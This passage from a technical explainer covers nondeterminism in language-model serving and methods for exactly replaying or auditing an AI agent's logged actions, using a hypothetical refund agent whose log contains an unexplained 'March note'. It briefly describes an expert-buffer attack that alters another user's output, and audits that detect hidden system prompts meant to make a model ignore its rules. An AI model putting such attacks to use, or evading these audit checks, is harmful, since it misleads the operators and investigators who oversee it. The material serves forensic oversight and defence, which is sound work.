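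The assumption of independence is a simplification, partly because the risk is very uneven and most tokens have practically no chance of flipping. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a small model's predictions at 32,640 token positions when each sequence was run alone and when sequences were run in batches of 32. The predicted token changed at 62 positions, all of them among the 4.3 per cent where the top two logits differed by less than 0.05.

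The errors are systematic rather than independent and random. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran each sequence alone twice, both runs produced the same tokens. In a separate comparison, batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical statistics, presumably because the software added numbers in the same order for all three. A server therefore switches between a few fixed orders of addition, and runs that use the same order change tokens at the same places.

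In He's test, 78 of 1,000 runs matched. If flips were independent, that would imply a rate of about 0.0026 per token. Flips scattered at that rate would have produced several hundred distinct completions, but he found 80. The simple formula, which assumes independent flips, can be much more accurate when averaged over many prompts. In another experiment by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, a model answered 256 mathematics questions with 197 flips in roughly 30,000 tokens. At an average length of 119 tokens, the formula predicts that about 46 per cent of the answers would match between the two batch sizes, and 46.2 per cent did. The close agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that the formula is more useful for many different prompts than for repeated runs of one prompt.

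A successful repeat can also mislead. One of their models gave identical logit gaps at every batch size they tested with sequences of 512 tokens, but with 384 tokens and batches of 8, rounding changed the gap at more than half the positions. An engineer who tested only the longer sequences could wrongly conclude that the system always gives the same output.

Rounding also matters above temperature zero, where *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes its effect as a shift in the token probabilities. In the earlier example, `lookup_order` covers the interval from 0 to 0.637 and `escalate_case` comes next. If rounding raises the logit of `lookup_order` by 0.01, the boundary moves to about 0.639. A logged random number of 0.638 would then select `lookup_order` instead of `escalate_case`, even though the two logits are far from tied.

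### How much precision and hardware matter

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems. They ran each test at temperature zero in each number format under 12 configurations, which combined two GPU types (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table gives the standard deviation across the configurations for two of the models on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, and MATH500, a set of 500.

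| Model and test | Accuracy, percentage points (BF16 / FP16 / FP32) | Answer length, tokens (BF16 / FP16 / FP32) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME'24 | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 9,190 / 5,990 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 / 1.12 / 0.12 | 2,774 / 2,090 / 139 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME'24 | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 211 / 48 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.83 / 0.36 / 0 | 53 / 15 / 0 |

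The DeepSeek model writes long chains of thought before it answers, which gives it many more chances to diverge. Its output limit was also higher, at 32,768 tokens against 2,048 for the other model, so its answers could differ more in length. The 9-point spread in accuracy warrants some caution because each AIME'24 problem is worth 3.3 points.

On MATH500, over 90 per cent of the DeepSeek model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, yet its accuracy varied by only about one point. Many of the differently worded answers presumably reached the same result, although gains on some problems may also have offset losses on others. A re-run of an incident can therefore fail to match the original text exactly but still have the same outcome. The shop's agent, for example, might phrase its reasoning differently each time but always refund the $900.

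In FP32, only 2.2 per cent of the answers diverged. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found a similar pattern, with 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32 over the same 32,640 predictions. However, replaying a BF16 run in FP32 does not reproduce the original rounding, so the answer is repeatable but may differ from the logged one.

The hardware itself had smaller effects. Yuan and colleagues found that the probability of the leading token tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, and slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S. They also found more variation in small batches, whereas Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical error size changed by only 3 per cent between batches of 2 and 64. The two teams used different models and measures, so it is unclear whether small batches are generally worse. Yuan and colleagues did not test models with more than 70 billion parameters,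 and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which adds another place where a small error can have a sudden effect. In these models, a layer contains many separate sub-networks, called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few that score highest, for example the top four. This lets a model have many weights but use only some of them for each token.

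The router selects experts the way a model chooses a token at temperature zero, by taking the highest scores. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) defines the margin as the gap between the scores of the last expert selected and the first one left out. A small error can replace one expert with another only if the margin is also small. The layer then multiplies the token's numbers by different weights. This selection is repeated in layer after layer, so there can be many near-ties before the model produces its logits.

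*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) compared the software used to train a model with the software used to run it, and found that about 10 per cent of the routers selected different experts. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made a similar comparison on a model with 24 mixture-of-experts layers. The two programs selected the same experts in every layer at only 8.0 per cent of the positions. The differences between their logits had a standard deviation of 0.240 at those positions, and 0.457 at positions where the selections differed in at least seven layers.

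These figures don't prove that routing caused all of the extra difference, since a larger error early in the model could change both the expert selections and the logits. Two different programs also tend to disagree more than one program run at two batch sizes. But an investigator who loads the archived weights into whatever software is at hand faces the same mismatch between programs. Even with the right checkpoint and tokens, most positions might pass through a different set of experts than they did during the incident.

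In some mixture-of-experts systems, one customer's request can also affect another's, independently of rounding, because each expert can process only a limited number of tokens. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) describes such a limit, which keeps one busy expert from delaying the rest. The limit is a chosen factor times the average number of tokens per expert. Tokens above it may skip that expert or go to another one. For example, if an expert has room for two tokens and two from other customers arrive first, it won't process a token from the refund email.

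*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) shows that an attacker could change the output of someone else's request by filling the experts that request needs. When experts accept tokens in batch order, the last request in the batch is the most vulnerable. The attack caused no errors in tests that put the target request first, but that position is not safe under every routing scheme.

Ordinary serving without such a limit does not have this problem, and He's test on Qwen3, a mixture-of-experts model, did not show it after he fixed the order of addition. If an operator imposes a limit, logging the batch size is no longer enough, because an exact re-run of the refund could require the other customers' requests from the same batch, in their original order.

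## Making model outputs exactly repeatable

If the camera shop's server had added its numbers in a fixed order on the afternoon of the refund, an engineer could later load the checkpoint, feed it the logged inputs and seed, and get the same refund call back, token for token. Researchers and software developers have built several methods for making outputs repeatable in this way. Nearly all of them must be running when the incident happens, because turning one on later makes the replays match each other but not necessarily the log.

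### Batch-invariant kernels

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order for every batch size, even where another order would be faster. A language model needs them for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, using a sum over the whole list. In matrix multiplication, the kernels from Thinking Machines Lab never split a sum among several cores, however small the batch. Attention lets a token draw on earlier tokens, so its sums run over the whole context. The simplest way to fix their order is to avoid dividing a context among cores. In one test in *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), this alone reduced throughput by 15 to 41 per cent when prompts varied in length, but by only 1 to 9 per cent when they were similar in length.

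The other two operations also slow down. *LLM-42* reports that the Thinking Machines normalisation kernel was up to 50 per cent slower than the default in the serving program SGLang. For matrix multiplication, NVIDIA's library reached 527 trillion operations per second on the test GPU, while the batch-invariant kernel reached 194 trillion. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, one generation step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels and 88.4 with batch-invariant ones.

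### What vLLM and SGLang now offer

Operators can switch on such kernels in two widely used serving programs. vLLM calls the setting batch-invariant mode, and SGLang calls it deterministic mode. *Vosti* reports tests of vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 that compared complete lists of logits bit by bit under four kinds of change:

- The server processed the prompt with different other requests.
- It divided a long prompt into pieces of a different size.
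- It computed the logits in one pass over the finished text instead of during generation.
- It took the beginning of the prompt from the cache.

On Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's mode matched in every comparison, and so did SGLang's with an attention kernel called FlashAttention 3. With another attention kernel, written in the programming language Triton, SGLang matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between generation and a single pass. The results for Gemma3-4B were much worse:

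| Program and attention kernel | Other requests | Prompt pieces | Single pass | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, normal mode | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, normal mode | 81 of 296 | 42 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 2 of 14 |
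| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

One cause is that some of Gemma's attention layers cover only a window of recent tokens. Whether FlashAttention 3 masks tokens outside the window depends on the longest context in the batch, and this choice also changes how it divides the sums. A long email from one customer could therefore change the logits for other customers' emails in the same batch. Most such differences are too small to change a token, but an operator who relies on one of these modes should test it with the model they will run.

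Vosti chooses its kernels at startup and never changes them during a run. It reuses cached results only after checking that they came from exactly the same tokens. Its developers proved parts of the design with automatic proof tools, and its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. It runs only on a single GPU and does not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which rules out many of the largest models.

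### CoRun: a fixed batch size for ordinary kernels

Most ordinary kernels treat every request in a batch alike. As long as the batch keeps its size, a request's result depends neither on its place in the batch nor on what the other requests contain. Zhao and colleagues call this position invariance, and their system CoRun relies on it:

1. It processes each prompt alone, so the calculation depends only on that prompt.
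2. It generates text in batches of one fixed size, 256 in their tests, and fills empty places with dummy tokens.
3. It stops the attention kernel from dividing contexts during generation. When several GPUs each hold part of a sum, it adds the parts in a fixed order.
4. It gives every request its own random-number generator.

The last step matters whenever the temperature is above zero. If all requests drew from one generator, another customer's request could finish early and shift the sequence, so that the refund agent received 0.7 instead of 0.5 and passed the case to staff. SGLang solves the same problem differently. For each candidate token, it computes a noise value from a hash that includes the request's seed, and picks the token with the highest value of

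zᵢ / T − ln(−ln uᵢ),

where uᵢ is the hash converted to a number between 0 and 1. The odd-looking second term has a distribution, named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, that makes each token win with exactly its softmax probability.

CoRun guarantees that a request gets the same output regardless of what other requests arrive or when, as long as the weights, settings, software, hardware and division of work among GPUs stay the same. To test this, its developers ran 32 prompts on each of three large models, first one at a time and then in a batch of 32, and all the outputs matched. This match is weak evidence because each output had at most 8 tokens. At a flip rate of 0.3 per cent per token, the lowest that Chu and colleagues measured, about 98 per cent of such short outputs would match without any remedy. The log-probabilities also matched exactly, which is much better evidence, because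 even rounding differences too small to change a token would change them.

CoRun's throughput was 15 to 324 per cent higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It works best on a busy server. When Zhao and colleagues ran a single request and padded the batch to more than 64 places, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode. A small organisation running its own server, with few requests at a time, would use most of its computation on the dummy tokens that pad the batch.

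### BlockLock: a fixed layout for the protected request

Processing prompts one at a time wastes capacity when several are waiting. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) processes them together in a fixed layout. One version, Rows, puts each prompt in a row of fixed width, fills the unused space with padding, and keeps the number of rows constant.

The other version, Pack, joins the prompts into one long block and always puts the protected request at the end. If the block has 384 positions and two prompts take up 180 and 192, Pack fills the remaining 12 with dummy tokens, so the protected prompt still ends at position 384. Tokens in one prompt cannot attend to tokens in another. Pack generates an answer only for the protected request.

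With ordinary batching, repeated runs of the same request agreed in 52.6 per cent of comparisons when the other requests in the batch changed. With BlockLock, they agreed in every comparison. Across eight datasets, Rows took 5.4 to 6.9 per cent longer on average than vLLM's normal mode, whereas the batch-invariant mode more than doubled the time. Qi and colleagues measured this with four requests and 64 output tokens each, on models without a mixture-of-experts design. In one code-editing workload with prompts of uneven length, Rows took 43.5 per cent longer than ordinary batching.

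They also report that Rows was about three times as fast as their imitation of CoRun. They measured this with four requests in a batch with 256 places, the situation in which CoRun performs worst.

### LLM-42: generate fast, then check

LLM-42 lets the server generate text at full speed and corrects it afterwards:

1. The system processes the prompt without mixing it arbitrarily with others, so the first output token is repeatable.
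2. It generates a stretch of tokens, typically 32 or 64, in whatever batch the server happens to be running.
3. A verifier runs the same model over this stretch in one pass, always with the same input size and therefore the same order of addition.
4. If the verifier picks the same tokens, the system releases them to the user. At the first mismatch, it takes the verifier's token and discards everything after it.
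5. The system replaces the cached results with the verifier's, so that earlier rounding differences can't affect later tokens, and continues from there.

Suppose the refund and escalation tools are nearly tied, and the fast run starts a call to the refund tool but the verifier picks the escalation tool. LLM-42 discards the refund call before the scaffolding receives it, and the case goes to staff.

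A longer stretch makes each check more efficient but wastes more work after a mismatch. *LLM-42* reports that its system recomputed 6.8 per cent of tokens with 32-token stretches and 46.4 per cent with 256-token stretches. The system therefore checks short stretches from several requests together.

Tests of LLM-42's speed when every request has to be repeatable have produced conflicting results. In its developers' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one workload, where it was 6 per cent slower. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than both CoRun and batch-invariant kernels. In their tests, LLM-42's verifier rejected 18 per cent of tokens on Qwen3-8B and 45 per cent on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a small rounding difference can send a token to different experts, which may explain the higher figure. Zhao and colleagues'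 results are probably the better guide for a large mixture-of-experts model, since the developers tested only one small model that wasn't a mixture of experts.

### Agreement between different GPUs

Providers replace their hardware, so an investigator may have to re-run an incident on a different type of GPU, which none of the methods above covers. Yuan and colleagues designed LayerCast for this case. It stores the weights in 16 bits but converts them to FP32 for every calculation. This reduces rounding errors, but the order of addition can still differ between GPUs. Different GPUs therefore usually produce the same text, but this isn't guaranteed.

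Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how much smaller errors help. They looked at the gap between the top two logits at 2.6 million positions. For small values of x, the share of positions with a gap below x was about ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17. A rounding difference Δ flips the token only if it is larger than the gap and points in the right direction, which it does half the time. The chance of a flip is therefore about

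p ≈ ½ ρ |Δ|.

In BF16, the median difference between GPU types was 0.063. With ρ = 0.1, that gives p ≈ 0.003, so about 96 per cent of 1,000-token answers would diverge. With LayerCast, the median difference between an A100 and an L40S was 0.000018, and about 0.09 per cent of answers would diverge. These figures are rough because they use the median instead of the full range of differences. Making the errors ten times smaller makes flips ten times rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

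Cooper and colleagues therefore built a successor, ReproFuse, that also fixes the order. It avoids tensor cores, the circuits that normally speed up matrix multiplication, because how they round differs between GPU generations and isn't documented by NVIDIA. It also divides each sum based only on the size of the matrices, so every GPU divides it the same way.

In tests, ReproFuse's matrix multiplications gave bit-for-bit identical results on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. Without any remedy, the three GPU types produced different text for 31 to 100 per cent of problems across twelve combinations of model and test. LayerCast reduced this to at most 0.51 per cent. With ReproFuse, the text still differed for only one problem in one combination, because the H100 used a different attention kernel. ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

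### Seeds and fingerprints in commercial APIs

A customer of a hosted model can't choose the kernels that run it. In 2023 OpenAI added a seed field to its API, along with a fingerprint, a short code that identifies the server configuration behind a response. The seed controls the random draw, and a changed fingerprint means that something on the servers has changed. OpenAI offered only best-effort repeatability. Two calls with the same seed and fingerprint can still return different text, because neither field reveals or fixes the batch. Support for such fields can differ between models and API versions, so the shop should save the documentation that applied on the day of the incident.

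Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Atıl and colleagues in which every hosted model tested gave varying output at settings that should have prevented it. Anyone who wants an exact re-run therefore has to ask the provider which mode its servers were using during the original run.

### Why a repeatable replay may differ from the original

Suppose the refund and escalation tools had almost equal logits, and rounding in that afternoon's batch put the refund ahead. After the incident, the shop switches on batch-invariant mode and re-runs the email 100 times at a temperature of zero. All 100 runs pass the case to staff. Because every run uses the same order of addition, together they give no more evidence that the log is wrong than a single run would. The original server may have used a different order.

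Agreement between replays does not show that the software works correctly. As *Vosti* points out, a program that always returned zeros would be perfectly repeatable.

Few actions depend on such a narrow margin. When Qi and colleagues changed the batch layout for 188 requests that required a tool call, the call changed in two cases. A deterministic replay will therefore often still return the original action, but an investigator can't assume that it has.

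### What an investigator can still try

If no deterministic mode was running, the best chance of an exact match is to rebuild the original conditions:

1. Use the same type and number of GPUs, the same software version and the same number format, with deterministic mode off. If the original GPUs are gone, it may be possible to imitate them. Cooper and colleagues mention Hawkeye, a program that reproduces the arithmetic of NVIDIA's tensor cores on ordinary processors, though about ten times more slowly.
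2. Set every date to the day of the incident. The chat template of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. When tests by Cooper and colleagues ran past midnight, up to 37.6 per cent of prompts seemed to diverge between GPUs for this reason alone.
3. Run each configuration at least twice. On an H100, Qi and colleagues got different outputs from the same prompt, sent alone, until they switched off the default attention library. In one case, a logit fell from 24.625 to 24.5 and another token took the lead.
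4. Start with the logged batch size, or try a range if the log doesn't include it. Vary the size of the prompt pieces and the use of the cache as well. Several batch sizes often share one order of addition, so a few well-spaced values can cover many.

If one of these runs reproduces several hundred logged tokens, the investigator can stop. The match is strong evidence that the inputs and checkpoint are correct, but it doesn't prove that the server used that batch size, because other sizes may give the same text.

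If none of them matches, there are too many possibilities to try them all. Requests join and leave a batch while the model is generating, so the order in which numbers are added can change from token to token. With just three possible orders per token, a 500-token answer has 3⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences of orders. Most would give the same text, but nobody can tell in advance which ones would change it.

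The investigator should look at the first token where a replay departs from the log. At a temperature of zero, if the logged token and the replay's token have almost the same logit, rounding is enough to explain the difference and further re-runs will add little. For BF16, Cooper and colleagues found a median gap of 0.125 at the points where different GPUs first diverged. If the logged token's logit is 5 lower than that of the replay's token, changing the batch size is unlikely to reproduce the logged token, and the investigator should look for a missing input, a wrong checkpoint or an altered log. Forced replay provides these logits without an exact re-run.

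### All requests or only some

Operators can't add determinism to a past run, so they have to decide in advance which requests should have it. *LLM-42* argues for making only selected requests deterministic. In SGLang's deterministic mode, one request that needs determinism slows down every other request in its batch. In one test with 11 requests, throughput fell from 931 tokens per second to 415. LLM-42 lets determinism be set for each request, and it reached 911 tokens per second when one of the 11 needed it.

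*LLM-42* also argues that creative tasks benefit from varied output. This argument is weaker, because the operator can give each request a new seed and log it. Outputs then vary between requests, but the operator can still reproduce any of them.

The case for covering all traffic is that nobody knows beforehand which request will cause harm, and the refund email looked like any other. Full coverage also makes a failed re-run informative, because rounding cannot explain a mismatch if the method works and every logged condition is the same.

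A reasonable compromise is to make outputs repeatable for every request that could lead to a consequential action. The camera shop could do this for each model call that offers the refund tool, but not for questions about opening hours. If one request in ten had to be repeatable, LLM-42 would probably slow the system only slightly. In a test on chat conversations with that proportion, it was 33 per cent faster than SGLang's deterministic mode.

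The methods compare as follows. Apart from LayerCast and ReproFuse, all of them assume the same type of GPU.

| Method | What it fixes | Measured speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | The order of addition for every batch size | 24–36% less throughput in SGLang (*LLM-42*); up to 74% less in vLLM (Zhao and colleagues) | Some models still give different logits |
| Vosti | The kernels and the reuse of cached results | 1.36–3.19 times the generation speed of vLLM's batch-invariant mode | One GPU, no mixture-of-experts models |
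| CoRun | The batch size during generation; prompts run alone | 15–324% more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Slow when few requests are active |
| BlockLock (Rows) | The batch size and the width of each row | 5.4–6.9% more time than vLLM's normal mode | Tested only on models without experts |
| LLM-42 | The calculation that checks the output | About 2% less throughput with 1 protected request in 11 | Many rejected tokens on a mixture-of-experts model |
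| LayerCast | Nothing; it reduces rounding errors | Slower than ReproFuse in every test | Text usually agrees between GPU types, without a guarantee |
| ReproFuse | The order of addition in matrix multiplication, on every GPU type tested | 1.17–3.1 times as fast as LayerCast | Attention can still differ |

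## Checking the log against the archived model

A single rounding difference can make an exact re-run produce different text. Forced replay avoids this problem because the archived model processes the tokens in the log instead of picking its own. If the provider logged the tokens, investigators can study the computation behind the refund without having the model reproduce the text. The probabilities the model assigns to those tokens in the same pass also help investigators judge whether the log came from that checkpoint.

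### One pass over the logged tokens

For the camera shop's refund, forced replay works like this:

1. An engineer loads the checkpoint and takes the exact token IDs of one logged call. These are the context (the system prompt, the email, the model's first output and the lookup result), followed by the output that contains the refund call.
2. The model processes the whole sequence in one pass and computes the logits at each position from the same preceding text as in the original run.
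3. The engineer converts the logits into probabilities at the logged temperature and reads off the probability of the token that actually comes next in the log.
4. The engineer keeps these probabilities only for tokens the model wrote. The pass also yields probabilities for the words of the customer's email, but the model didn't choose those.
5. The software saves the activations that investigators want to examine, for example those just before the tool's name.

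Each call needs its own pass if the scaffolding changed the history between calls. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a system for training agents, lists changes that scaffolding makes when it sends earlier messages back to the model. It may reformat a tool call's arguments, insert an empty object where there were no arguments, or leave out the reasoning. An engineer who rebuilt the first call from the history in the second could score text that the model never wrote.

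In a forced replay, rounding can't change the text, but it still shifts the probabilities and activations slightly. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* measured the shift in probabilities by generating about 20 million tokens with SGLang, then running the same tokens through Megatron, a training program, with the same weights. The KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical, averaged 0.00064 per token for a dense model (one without experts) and 0.0015 for a mixture-of-experts model.

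In the mixture-of-experts model, 94 per cent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer, so some of the recovered activations would come from experts that were not used in the original run. The remedy is to log the expert choices as well and impose them during the replay, which cut the divergence to 0.00075. *Miles v0.1* estimates that these choices take up roughly 60 megabytes for a sequence of 32,000 tokens in a model with 60 mixture-of-experts layers and eight experts per token. The token IDs for the same sequence take up about 0.13 megabytes.

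### How probable the logged text is

The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated from the text before it. Such products soon become too small to handle, so engineers add logarithms instead:

ln P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = Σₜ ln P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the context and y₁ to yₙ are the output tokens. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the sum is −0.105 − 0.693 − 0.223 = −1.02, which corresponds to a probability of 0.36.

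A low total is not suspicious in itself, because any particular long text is improbable. Investigators need to know what total to expect. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a method for checking which model a provider is running, includes a suitable measure. The surprisal of a token is sₜ = −ln pₜ. If the model draws a token at random from its own distribution, the average surprisal is the entropy, Hₜ = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which the engineer can calculate from the replayed logits. For a stretch of text,

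score = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²),

where σₜ² is the variance of the surprisal at position t. If the model sampled the text under the assumed settings, each difference sₜ − Hₜ is zero on average, and the score for a long text should usually lie between about −2 and 2. A large positive score means that the text contains more surprising tokens than the model would normally write.

Suppose the refund output had 38 tokens and forced replay gave these figures:

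| Logged text | Tokens | Surprisal | Expected surprisal | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The customer says a manager has agreed to the refund." | 11 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.1 | −0.3 |
| "The note from March confirms this." | 7 | 31.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| "I will refund the order." | 6 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| The refund call for $900 | 14 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The second sentence has a probability of e^−31.5, or about 2 in 100 trillion, and the logged context contains no note from March. The refund call looks ordinary only because the model had already written that a note confirmed the approval, so an investigator who checked only the call would miss the problem.

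A score for the whole run might not reveal it either. If the run included another 2,000 ordinary tokens with the same variance per token, the overall score would be only about 0.7. Investigators should therefore score each sentence separately. With hundreds of sentences, a few will score high by chance, and the normal distribution is a poor approximation for short stretches. Investigators should therefore check how often similar scores occur in other runs from the same deployment.

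If the provider stored log-probabilities during the incident, the engineer can compare them with the replayed ones. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* suggests comparing them in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because the typical difference between two programs then hardly depends on how confident the model was. A drop of 0.5 in log-odds lowers a probability of 0.999 to 0.998 and one of 0.010 to 0.006. The second change looks much larger as a ratio, though the numerical disagreement is the same. Mixture-of-experts models occasionally show very large differences, so a large difference on one token in these models is weak evidence that something is wrong.

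### What the logged seed adds

Without the seed, any reasonably probable token is compatible with the model. With it, the engineer can predict which token the sampler should have picked. Many serving programs, including vLLM, add seeded noise to the logits as SGLang does. This is called the Gumbel-max method, and it picks the token with the largest value of

zᵢ / T + gᵢ, where gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ).

The seed determines each random number uᵢ, so for a known seed the winner is fixed.

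Suppose the refund tool has a logit of 2.00, the escalation tool has 1.75, and the temperature is 1. The seed gives u = 0.30 for the refund and 0.70 for the escalation, so the noise values are −0.19 and 1.03. The totals are 1.81 and 2.78, so the sampler should have picked the escalation tool. If the log shows a refund, that choice conflicts with the seed by a margin of 0.97.

Karvonen and colleagues built DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", around this margin. They multiply the expression above by T, so that the margin is in units of logits:

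margin = maxᵢ (zᵢ + T gᵢ) − (z* + T g*)

The asterisk marks the logged token. The margin is zero when the logged token is the predicted one. When the logged token falls outside the top-k or top-p cut-offs, the margin is infinite and is replaced with a fixed maximum before averaging over many tokens.

The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 prompts, with up to 512 output tokens each. The honest runs used different GPUs and layouts. Each faulty run changed one thing: the seed, the temperature, the weight precision or the cache precision. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. Each value is the probability that a batch of tokens from the faulty setup has a higher average margin than an honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

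| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.983 | 0.867 | 0.695 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

When the checker used the same GPU type, layout and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change. The refund output has only 38 tokens, which is probably enough to test the seed but not the cache. To test the cache, the investigator could pool the agent's other outputs from that day, as long as the deployment hadn't changed.

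A few matching tokens are weak evidence, because 76 to 85 per cent of tokens matched even with the wrong seed. The model often gives one token such a high probability that the sampling noise doesn't change which token is chosen. At a match rate of 85 per cent, 100 matches in a row would happen by chance about once in 10 million attempts, assuming each match is independent.

The method depends on knowing how the software turns a seed into noise. Karvonen and colleagues describe a version for samplers that choose a token by finding which interval a random number falls in. They also sketch one for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the main model accepts or replaces them. To check a speculative decoding run, investigators need both models and a record of how each token was produced. At a temperature of zero, they don't need a seed and only check that each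 logged token had the highest logit or came very close.

If the seed is missing, investigators can use the average surprisal instead, though it needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens to detect a problem such as quantisation and is easier to evade. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a 4-bit model until its average surprisal matched that of the original, the surprisal test did little better than guessing, while the seed-based margin still detected the change.

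A provider can prepare for short incidents by saving a fingerprint of the activations, which is a handful of numbers computed from them with a fixed random projection. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights this way. In the hardest case tested, an 8-bit cache on a different GPU type, a reliable check required storing about 7 bytes per token. That is 0.7 megabytes for a run of 100,000 tokens, compared with more than 100 gigabytes for the full activations.

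### Finding the cause of a mismatch

The sentence about the March note has several possible explanations, and the engineer can test each of them:

| Explanation | What usually shows up | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong checkpoint | High scores in many outputs, including those of other runs | Check the hash, then replay the same tokens through neighbouring checkpoints |
| Missing system prompt or other input | High scores where the text draws on the missing material | Add the suspected input and replay |
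| Different quantisation | Many small differences spread over the text | Score the same tokens with both versions of the weights |
| Edited log | A sudden rise at the changed text, and tokens that conflict with the seed | Check the seed, the hash chain and the provider's copy |
| Rare sample | Improbable tokens that still lie within the cut-offs | Check whether the logged seed picks exactly those tokens |

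The engineer should first check for a missing input, because the sentence mentions a document that isn't in the log. Suppose a backup of the agent's memory contains a note from March that pre-approves this customer's refunds. Adding the note to the context lowers the sentence's surprisal from 31.5 to 7, and the seed now predicts all seven tokens. That would be strong evidence that the note was in the original context. The evidence depends on the note having been found in the backup, because almost any invented note that mentions March would also make the sentence more probable.

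The sampling cut-offs can rule out a rare sample as the explanation for a token. If the shop used top-k sampling with k = 50 and "March" ranked 4,000th in the logged context, the sampler could not have picked it. Tokens near the boundary need more care. When Karvonen and colleagues replayed honest vLLM runs, up to about 0.1 per cent of tokens fell outside the cut-offs, presumably because rounding had moved them across.

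The seed can also reveal an edit. The noise for each token normally depends on its position in the output, so if someone inserted the seven-token sentence afterwards, every later token would be checked against the wrong noise. At the match rates above, three to five of the 20 tokens after the insertion should conflict with the seed. A replacement of the same length would not cause this shift, but the new tokens would still have to match the seed.

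Quantisation is an unlikely cause of one sharp peak. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) could not reliably tell 8-bit versions of two models from the originals, but detected hidden system prompts meant to make a model ignore its rules. *API-TAIL* similarly tested a service that adds its own system prompt, and flagged it in 79 per cent of audits with short replies and 99 per cent with longer ones. Services with 4-bit weights passed the audits with short replies.

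The engineer can test for quantisation directly by following *RATIO* (2026), which scores each token of a quantised model's output under both the quantised and the full-precision weights. The context is identical, so any systematic difference comes from the weights. The test requires the quantised file that was in use. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) shows why quantising the archived originals again may not recreate that file. In a pilot with one version of the program llama.cpp, the same weights produced three different files, depending on how and where the program had been built, and the published file matched none of them. A provider should therefore archive the file it served.

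Replaying a log in different software can produce a mismatch that looks like a fault in the weights. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest runs with Hugging Face's software had an average margin of 0.06, compared with 0.05 for 4-bit weights in vLLM. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that differences between serving programs can cause false results. Before blaming the weights, the engineer should use the same software to replay a few runs that are known to be sound.

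Unlogged settings can have this effect too. Some providers apply penalties that lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. When *API-TAIL* left such penalties out of its calibration, it wrongly flagged the model developer's own service in up to 27 per cent of audits.

### What a good match leaves open

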